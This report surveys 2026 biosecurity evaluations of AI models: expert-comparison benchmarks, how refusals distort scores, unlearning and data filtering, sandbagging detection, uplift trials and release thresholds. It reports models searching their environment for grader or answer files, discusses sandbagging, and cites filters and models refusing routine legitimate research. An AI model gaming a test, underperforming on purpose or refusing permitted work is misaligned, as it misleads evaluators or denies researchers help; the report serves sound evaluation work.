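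In Meta's tests, scores also varied greatly with the question format. The four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the questions with one right option and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the multiple-response ones. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap could be due to difficulty, but readers would judge the models very differently depending on which score they saw.

### Scores in late 2026

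The next table compares three models on SecureBio's tests. Code World Model is Meta's programming model from the previous section, and Beam is a general model whose weights anyone can download. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from SecureBio's own evaluation, which leaves out questions the model refused to answer.

| Test | Experts | Code World Model | Beam | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 23.8% | 52% | 57.7% |
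| HPCT | 31% | 31.2% | 61% | 65.9% |
| MBCT | 33% | 32.7% | 48.5% | not reported |
| WCB | 14% | not reported | 37.9% | 61.6% |

The VCT row combines results from two versions of the test. Code World Model answered the 101 text-only questions of the original. Beam answered the 107 text-only questions of VCT-V2, for which the expert score is 21.1%. Astra's figure is also for VCT-V2.

Other open models also scored above the expert figure of 31% on the HPCT. Reflection compared Beam with 12 of them, and all 13 models scored at least 48.3%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Beam came first with 61%, but the ranking means very little because the top five were within one percentage point of each other and the margin of error with 100 questions is almost ten points either way. On the other tests, the best open models were GLM-5.2, with 56.4% on the VCT, and Kimi K3, with 59.3% on the MBCT and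 47.9% on WCB.

OpenAI runs four tests on each new model and compares the results with a threshold based on expert performance. Two of the tests, the VCT and ProtocolQA, come from outside sources. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
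| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is above the threshold on three of four tests. On the tacit knowledge test, this conclusion depends entirely on how OpenAI treats refusals.

On the two tests with written answers about faulty protocols, Astra scores below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA (41% against 54%) and above it on TroubleshootingBench (48% against 36.4%). The threshold differs more between the tests than Astra's score does. This makes sense, because ProtocolQA has gross errors in common protocols that many scientists will have used, while TroubleshootingBench has subtler errors in somebody else's private procedures. Whether a model "beats the experts" can therefore depend as much on how familiar the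 experts are with the material as on what the model knows.

### Do the models outperform experts?

The best models outperform experts in the narrow sense that, on several private tests, they agree with a reviewed answer key far more often than a specialist who works alone for up to half an hour. Some of the conditions favoured the people. The virologists could search the internet, while Beam had no tools and got a single turn to answer each question. The claim is weaker for experts as they normally work.

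The most important restriction on the experts in the baseline was that they could not consult colleagues. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's article recalls that, when an experiment failed, it was common to seek advice from several colleagues, each with years of experience in a particular technique. The answer key, by contrast, was the work of several people, because other experts reviewed and edited every question. SecureBio interprets the result as showing that individual experts are surprisingly poor at identifying the expert consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it. It might be fairer to compare the model with three virologists working together.

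OpenAI's 2025 model card gives two expert baselines for ProtocolQA, 42% for the median expert and 54% for the experts' consensus. If that is right, pooling the experts' answers raised the score 12 percentage points above the median expert's. But Wallace and colleagues and the Astra system card both describe the 54% as the score of the 80th-percentile expert, so it is unclear which description is correct. Either way, Astra's 41.4% is slightly below the median expert's score, and it rises above the median only if refusals count as correct.

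The time limit probably lowers the human scores too, although there is no data on how much. Half an hour is a long time for an exam question, but a scientist might think about a real problem for days. Weak incentives could also lower the scores, because people whose pay doesn't depend on the result may give up sooner than they would if their own experiment had failed. OpenAI describes the qualifications of the scientists who took ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but not how long they had or whether they earned more for correct answers.

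These effects are unlikely to close the gap for the strongest models. Even if better conditions raised the average virologist's VCT score to 31%, the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, Astra would still be about 25 points ahead. The effects matter more for a model such as Code World Model, which Meta describes as roughly on par with human experts because it scored 23.8%.

The SecureBio baselines are more convincing than most because they match questions to people's specialities. This partly addresses xAI's worry that human baselines underestimate how well experts do in their own field, though an expert's stated speciality can still be much broader than a single question. WCB's baseline is weaker because the questions need knowledge that only a few people have, while the comparison group is PhD-level biologists in general, who scored about 14%. A model that beats them has probably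 not been compared with the people who would know the answers.

The number of experts is also small. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 people's scores, so it depends on the best two or three. The experts answered only one question per protocol, 52 in total.

Exact-match scoring exaggerates the lead. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, the virologists' 22% corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and Astra's 56% to about 89%. Astra is still clearly ahead, but its lead of about 15 percentage points in judging statements is less dramatic than an exact-match score two and a half times as high. Publishing edit distances for the experts as well as the models would show how often a wrong answer was only one statement off.

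The same arithmetic limits how high any model can score. If the answer key is wrong about one statement in twenty, a model that knows everything will match it on only about 77% of five-statement questions. Progress on some of these tests may already be slowing for reasons like this. SecureBio's HPCT score for Astra was 65.9%, compared with 66.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On WCB, Astra scored 61.6% and Sol scored 67.6%. Both differences are within the margin of error.

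OpenAI says that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, along with the tacit knowledge test. Astra still gets about half the TroubleshootingBench questions wrong, so saturation would be surprising unless more knowledge wouldn't help with many of the remaining questions. Evaluators can't easily check this by asking experts, who do worse on these questions than the model. SecureBio has drawn the same conclusion about relying on experts from its disputed answers, and is looking for ways to measure progress in subjects where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

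## Telling missing knowledge from withheld knowledge

A model's score can underestimate its knowledge. Suppose an evaluator asks a model why a rye loaf turned out gummy and gets no usable answer. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but refuse to answer. The developer's separate filter may have blocked the reply. The evaluator may have tested the model poorly, for instance by cutting it off before it finished reasoning. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately giving a wrong answer.

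All these cases produce the same score, but they aren't equally dangerous. A model that withholds the knowledge might reveal it if someone gets past the safeguards, which can't happen with a model that lacks it.

### How refusals change a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions about bread. The table uses invented numbers to show the model's score with no refusals and with three different patterns of 30 refusals.

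| What the model refuses | Right | Wrong | Refused | Refusals count as errors | Refusals dropped | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Questions at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| Mostly questions it couldn't answer | 54 | 16 | 30 | 54% | 77% | 84% |
| Mostly questions it could answer | 33 | 37 | 30 | 33% | 47% | 63% |

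If the model refuses questions at random, counting the refusals as errors lowers its score from 60% to 42%, and dropping them brings it back to 60%. But a model is more likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier for it than the rest. In that case, dropping the refusals can give a score anywhere from 47% to 77% for the same knowledge. An evaluator can't tell which row applies, because nobody knows how the model would have answered the questions it refused.

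The true score lies between the score counting refusals as wrong and the score counting them as correct. If a model refuses 30% of the questions, those two scores are 30 points apart. OpenAI's two figures for GPT-6 Astra on its tacit knowledge test, 63.3% and 90.0%, imply that the model refused about 27% of the questions. Excluding those questions would give a score of about 86%, which is also above the expert threshold of 80%.

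Counting refusals as errors changes a score little when refusals are rare. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score on World-Class Biology both ways. The model refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those refusals raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth among 13 models.

When models refuse more often, the choice between dropping refusals and counting them as failures can decide which model comes first. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave models 111 tasks that involve working out from experimental data what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. They tested each model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness led with 50.3% when they dropped refusals. When they counted refusals as failures, it fell to 42.3%, and Grok 4.6 in xAI's harness led with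 44.1%. Opus refused 17% of its attempts, and Grok less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues prefer to leave refused tasks out of the score, because a model can show its ability only on tasks it attempts, and because refusing some of these tasks may be right. Their own results show that this can inflate scores. On questions about how easily a pathogen spreads, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% in one harness and 58% in another. The model had refused tasks in the first harness that it attempted and failed in the second, so its perfect score came partly from skipping hard questions, as in the third row of the table. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and refused answers would let readers calculate the score in the way that suits their question.

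### Poor elicitation

A model may also lose marks because of test details unrelated to biology. When Reflection AI ran SecureBio's multiple-response tests, the instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the answer should go. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the grading software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading so that models that had picked the right statements got credit.

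Scores also depend on the number of attempts. On one task from *ABC-Bench*, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but 51.6% when Reflection took the best of three attempts at each problem. The first figure is a better guide to what a user gets from a single request, and the second to what the model can do for someone who can recognise a good answer.

More effort by evaluators doesn't always raise a model's score. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer each question many times and took its most common answer, but its scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting did not improve. Such a result makes it more likely that the model has reached its limit, though another approach might still do better. A score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and how close it is to the real limit depends on how hard the evaluators tried.

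### Testing a version that does not refuse

The most direct way to distinguish refusal from ignorance is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers keep such "helpful-only" versions for internal use because they need evaluations to show how much harm would be possible if the safeguard of refusal failed.

The difference between missing and withheld knowledge matters most for models with open weights, which users can alter and the developer can't recall. Wallace and colleagues criticize developers of open models for estimating possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. The team took a different approach with gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

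Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests, one of which asks for long written answers about biological threats. The released version of the model scored 0.0 on that test because it refused to answer. It rarely refused on the other three, whose questions look harmless. They then tested a version that refused almost nothing and had received extra training in biology and in using a web browser. This version scored above the expert baseline on the long-answer test.

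The rise happened partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had improved at biology, so it overstates how much knowledge the refusals alone were hiding. But it shows that the zero was not evidence that the model lacked knowledge.

Removing refusals could also damage a model and make it look less capable than it is. Wallace and colleagues found that a non-refusing version could keep its performance on general science questions, which makes such damage less likely. They also found that the model stayed below the expert baseline at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Refusals could not explain this weakness, so it is much better evidence of a real gap than a low score from the released version would have been.

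The comparison with other companies' open models is less fair because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the models could do at worst. With closed models, outside evaluators can test a non-refusing version only if the developer provides one.

### Tests of willingness

Developers also want to know whether the released version refuses the right requests. SecureBio wrote *BioTIER* to measure this. Of its 542 prompts, 398 are requests that a model should refuse from an ordinary user. The other 144 are harmless questions that it should answer, some of them close to sensitive subjects. SecureBio gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times, and a jury of three language models judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for.

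Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless questions it refused were near the boundary.

These figures don't measure knowledge, because the jury ignores whether an answer is correct. A model that wrongly recommends longer kneading to fix gummy rye counts as just as willing as one that gives good advice. A high refusal rate doesn't measure knowledge either, since a model can refuse a question it couldn't have answered.

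Refusal rates can also change within weeks. SecureBio tested four of the models again in July 2026, after first running them in May.

| Model | Correct refusals, May | Correct refusals, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but in July almost all came from a filter in Google's interface. A filter changes what users receive without changing the model's knowledge.

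Refusal rates vary between tests, so the rate from one can't be used to correct the score on another. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests in *BioTIER* but only 4.9% of the questions in World-Class Biology, which are about advanced research and don't openly ask for anything harmful.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests whether models are willing to do longer tasks in which they can open files and use tools. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations had a higher refusal rate on the routine tasks than on the hazardous ones.

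The developers' filters caused most of these refusals by blocking the task before the model began to reason about it. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. The researchers think the filters react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in legitimate research. A task that mentions a toxin, for instance, may be part of developing an antivenom.

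The hidden hazards also make ignorance look like willingness. To refuse one of these tasks for the right reason, a model has to analyse the data and recognise the danger. If it goes ahead, it may be willing to help with something dangerous, or it may not have noticed the danger. The results can therefore understate the caution of a model that lacks the knowledge to spot the hazard, much as refusals on a knowledge test can understate what a model knows.

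### Unlearning and whether knowledge comes back

A developer could try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead of relying on refusals. Researchers call this unlearning when the model has already finished its main training. Li and colleagues introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. RMU retrains part of the model to scramble the activations for hazardous text while leaving those for ordinary text alone. It does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

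‖new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖new(ordinary) − old(ordinary)‖²

Here "new" and "old" are the activations of the retrained and original models at one chosen layer. The direction u is random but fixed, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The first term is small when hazardous text produces activations near this meaningless target, which give later layers little usable information. The second term is small when ordinary text produces the same activations in both models. The weight of the second term is α.

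RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score almost to the level of guessing, while the model's overall MMLU score fell by only about one point. The model neither refused nor answered correctly, so it looked ignorant. But the knowledge may still be in the weights if RMU only stops the later layers from using it.

One way to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it is to train it a little more and see how quickly the knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training (each a small adjustment to the weights) consistently undo existing methods for making models resist tampering. They also describe existing unlearning methods, including Li and colleagues' work, as vulnerable to attempts to recover the knowledge.

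Their own experiment used circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations for harmful text. The protection quickly failed when they trained the treated model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The articles can't have taught it the missing biology, because models that had never learned the biology gained nothing from the same training. The treated model must therefore have had the knowledge all along.

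This experiment shows why a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. O'Brien and colleagues did not run it on RMU, so we can't tell from it how quickly RMU would fail.

### Filtering the training data

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* gained nothing from the Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues built these models, each with 6.9 billion weights, to test whether a model would stay ignorant of material removed from its training data.

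They began with a list of terms common in papers related to biological threats. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, a program that determined whether to keep it. More than 90% of documents didn't need the classifier, so the filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training text.

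The filtered models scored lower on WMDP-Bio but did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They also passed the test that circuit breaking had failed. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. One would expect such slow recovery if they had to learn the subject from scratch.

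The open-book test also helps tell apart the causes of a low score. The filtered models did well on it, so they could follow the questions and use the facts, and had previously lacked the facts themselves. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer, which missing facts can't explain.

Circuit breaking therefore protects against something that filtering does not, and combining the two gave the best protection overall. But every combination failed when the researchers both trained the model further and let it read the relevant text.

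The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models with no training as chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them soon after the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so a much stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the data left after filtering. They also caution that their attempts to restore the knowledge give only a lower bound on what a determined person could achieve.

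Even a rising score doesn't always mean knowledge has returned. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biology to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models harder to teach, but the models' scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological language helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

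Milder filtering seems to achieve much less. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. They compared it with o4-mini, which performs about as well in general but did not have its biology data reduced in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology too. This is not surprising if most facts appear in many documents, because halving the documents leaves plenty of copies.

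Developers of models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text have left data from dangerous pathogens out of training. But Scale AI describes joint research with SecureBio and others showing that harmful knowledge may persist in these models and that common techniques can recover it. The finding may not carry over to language models, because the sequence models learn from patterns that different organisms share.

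### Sandbagging and awareness of the test

Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. A score far below chance might reveal it. On a test of 868 questions with four options each, guessing will usually give a score between 22% and 28%, so a model that scored 10% would have to recognise many of the right answers to avoid them. But a model that imitated a weaker one, by missing the hard questions and getting the easy ones right, would not score below chance, and this check would miss it.

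Researchers therefore need cases in which they already know whether a model is withholding knowledge. In an auditing game, one team prepares models, some of which sandbag (underperform on purpose), and another team tries to identify the ones that do. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) announced a study in which the British government's AI Security Institute used such a game to evaluate ten detection methods. A method that works in the game could still miss a model that had learned to sandbag without anyone training it to.

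Further training might help distinguish missing knowledge from withheld knowledge, as it does with unlearning. If a short period of training on harmless questions greatly raised a model's score on dangerous ones, the model probably had the knowledge already. A small improvement would be harder to interpret, because the model might only have become better at taking exams.

A model that sandbags only during tests must recognise that it is being tested. Some models do think about this in biological tests. Reflection AI read the reasoning that 13 open models wrote during a DNA design task from *ABC-Bench*. Several discussed how an evaluator would probably grade their work. One model, Beam, searched its working environment for files that might contain a grader or the expected answers, and another, Inkling 1T, looked for hidden instructions. Neither found anything useful.

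These models seem to have been trying to raise their scores, which is the opposite of sandbagging. The behaviour didn't correlate with success either. Inkling 1T solved the task in every attempt, but so did GLM-5.2, which hardly mentioned grading and never searched.

A model can even lower its score by accident when it reasons about the grader. On a second *ABC-Bench* task, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would check only part of its work, and submitted plans that earned little or no credit. An evaluator who saw only the score could have mistaken this for a lack of ability or for sandbagging.

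## What a knowledge score says about real danger

Even an accurate score measures only how well a model answers questions by itself, whereas an attack would need a person who can use the answers. Researchers have run uplift studies, which test how much models help people use this knowledge, in the laboratory and in written exercises.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked replies can't explain the results.

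Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no methods, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so.

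Most of the other results favoured the people with models. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the people without models, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, it was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). But the researchers compared several tasks, each in two ways, so one p-value below 0.05 is not very surprising.

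Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. It still suggests that the models helped people get started and get further.

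### What the null result can and cannot exclude

People with models completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore consistent with models hindering novices or more than doubling their chances, but not with models letting a third of novices finish.

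So few people succeeded that the trial was less able to detect an effect than its designers intended. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval they estimated, so the results are compatible with the relative effect the trial was designed to detect.

Their later calculation of the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, supports the same conclusion. A trial of this size would miss the effect 64% of the time if models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 27% of the time if models tripled the odds.

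Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate of uplift in a real laboratory, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The model also uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others, which helps only if the effects are reasonably similar.

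The gains on the three core tasks do not seem to compound. The researchers estimate a 1.32-fold gain for the whole core sequence, whereas compounding a 1.42-fold gain across the three tasks would make it almost threefold.

The upper limit of about 2.6 applies to an average novice using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do.

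### Why good answers did not lead to good results

Hong and colleagues chose the models, including OpenAI's o3, partly for their high scores on the VCT and similar tests. Yet the models did not detectably increase the number of novices who finished the work.

One explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those given access to models never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

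People who could use models also lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those who couldn't became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

The results don't fit neatly with the idea that people had enough knowledge and lacked only manual skill. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells by eye, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, far more than the researchers expected. People struggled much more with assembling DNA, where they had to select the right pieces and reagents, and the models often suggested wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's.

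Part of the bottleneck in 2025 was therefore bad advice, which a better model could fix, though a model can do less about poor manual skill.

Uplift seems to be larger when the work happens entirely on a computer. According to Chan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of such tasks, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A correct answer from the model may be all a person needs for a computer task, but in a laboratory they still have to act on it.

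### Trials of planning

Researchers more often run a cheaper kind of trial, in which people write a plan and experts judge it. In an influential early study with models from the summer of 2023, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

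A p-value of 0.64 means that, if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. It does not mean that the models probably made no difference. With 15 teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's larger study of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was also not statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable.

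Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much bigger study of a newer model before its release. The study had 527 usable entries across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, of which 139 were biological. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan without it and used it to revise that plan on another day. Experts marked the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

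The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. In biology, no uplift met this standard, even though experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better. A plan can contain expert-level instruction and still be no more likely to succeed than one written with a search engine.

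This null result is more informative than RAND's because the same method, with slightly fewer participants, found material uplift in the radiological scenario, so the study could detect an effect. But the standard for material uplift is strict. A model that helped people write a first draft but didn't help those revising one would not meet it, although an attacker might need only the first draft. The experts also had to predict whether plans would work, since nobody could ethically carry them out.

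### Twenty novices and two models

Reflection AI used a much smaller planning trial to help decide whether to release the weights of its model Beam. An outside firm recruited 20 people who had no scientific or technical education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. They had five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory project using only the model they were given.

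An expert marked each plan against a rubric of 14 weighted items. For safety reasons, the rubric's designers had left out several important steps.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | 4 | 56 |

Only one person in the Beam group scored above zero, so that person's score can be calculated from the group's mean. In the Kimi K3 group, one person's 56 points made up about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would be about 1.1.

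Reflection acknowledges that the sample is small and the difference is not statistically significant, then writes that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". The data do not support this conclusion, because the trial had no group without a model.

A person who scores zero with a model can't have scored lower without it, so on this scale the model gave no measurable help to 17 of the 20 participants. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much it helped the person who scored 56. Kimi K3 provided a lot of uplift if that person would have scored zero with only a search engine, but it may have provided little if they were unusually good at research.

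The outlying score of 56 still matters because a single successful attacker would be enough to cause harm. With one such score among ten people, the share of similar novices who could do as well with Kimi K3 might be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Nobody came close with Beam, but the share could still be as high as 31%. These 95% intervals are wide because ten people are too few to estimate how common rare successes are.

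Some of the zeros may also reflect refusals. Beam refuses about two-thirds of the dangerous requests in *BioTIER*, and if the pre-launch version behaved similarly, refusals may have left its users with little help. Zeros caused by refusals would be poor reassurance about a model with open weights. The participants also had no internet access outside the model, while a real attacker would have both the model and the internet.

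The trial weakly supports the narrower claim that Beam adds little to what people can already get from Kimi K3. Reflection based its overall decision on this kind of comparison with existing open models. Drawing on its other tests as well, it rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited". It is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. If developers use this comparison repeatedly, every release can pass because each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, but together the releases can still raise the risk substantially.

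### Models that act as well as answer

A person can leave some steps to a model. *ABC-Bench*, published by SecureBio in 2026, tests models as agents that can run programs, check the results and try again. Software grades what they produce. Its three tasks correspond to different steps in acquiring a hazardous DNA sequence but don't cover the whole path.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each task they finished, and worked 175 hours in total.

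| Task | Experts' mean score | Range of models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Getting past a safeguard on DNA orders | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 51% to 100% |

The scores include partial credit and exclude refusals, which were common on the safeguard task. Three of the eight models refused that task every time, and another refused it more than 90% of the time, so the range in that row comes from only four models. Every model that gave usable results beat the median expert. Models did best where published instructions exist and worst on the safeguard task, which required a new idea.

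The human baseline probably exaggerates the models' lead. Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task, and some lost marks because of programming mistakes. For at least two of the tasks, a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing code. The benchmark shows that the models are better than many biologists at biology tasks framed as programming, which is a narrower skill than biology itself.

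SecureBio also checked whether success on a computer carried over to a physical machine. It asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write instructions for a robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A person loaded the robot, sent the model photographs and passed on any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues also had access to o4-mini, and most of them failed to assemble DNA. The comparison is imperfect because the kit came with the right ingredients and instructions, while the novices had to choose their own. Still, it suggests that automation can remove some of the manual work that stopped people in 2025. Someone would still need to obtain the robot and the materials, which *ABC-Bench* doesn't test.

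### How scores enter release decisions

Laboratory trials are too slow to guide most releases. Two of the companies in the study by Hong and colleagues released new models while it was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. Companies therefore use written tests to decide whether a model needs closer attention.

In practice, a company uses a low score to rule out danger. If a model knows much less than an expert, it probably can't guide a novice through a difficult project, and the company can release it without special safeguards. This argument no longer works once the model beats the experts. The company then needs other evidence that the model is safe, or it has to add safeguards.

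OpenAI uses the level "High" for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It first applied this level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic combined uplift trials, knowledge questions and expert reviews, and could not rule out that the model provided dangerous uplift. It released the model with stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3.

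The label "High" records a decision about what to do when the evidence is unclear, rather than a measurement of danger. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background create, obtain and deploy such weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model can stand in for rare specialists or greatly speed up their work.

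In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A month earlier, it had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 with much less confidence, and said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so decisions before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

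Once a company assumes that its models have reached CB-1, meaning that they might give a novice dangerous help, another high score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting adds little. The company now has to judge whether experts get dangerous help too, and question-and-answer tests are poorly suited to that. Anthropic therefore asks teams of experts to work on hard problems with the model.

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an exercise in which teams used the model in two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas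 were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold.

These estimates of time saved come from the opinions of graders and participants, not from a comparison group. Such opinions may be unreliable, since the people without models in the laboratory trial became steadily more convinced that models would have helped them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear how high the result would have had to be to change it. The criticism is fair, because a precise limit set in advance lets outsiders check whether a company kept to it. Without one, each modest improvement can look too small to justify changing course.

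The decision also affects honest users. Anthropic sells a more restricted version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, called Claude Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to Opus 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a life sciences verification programme.

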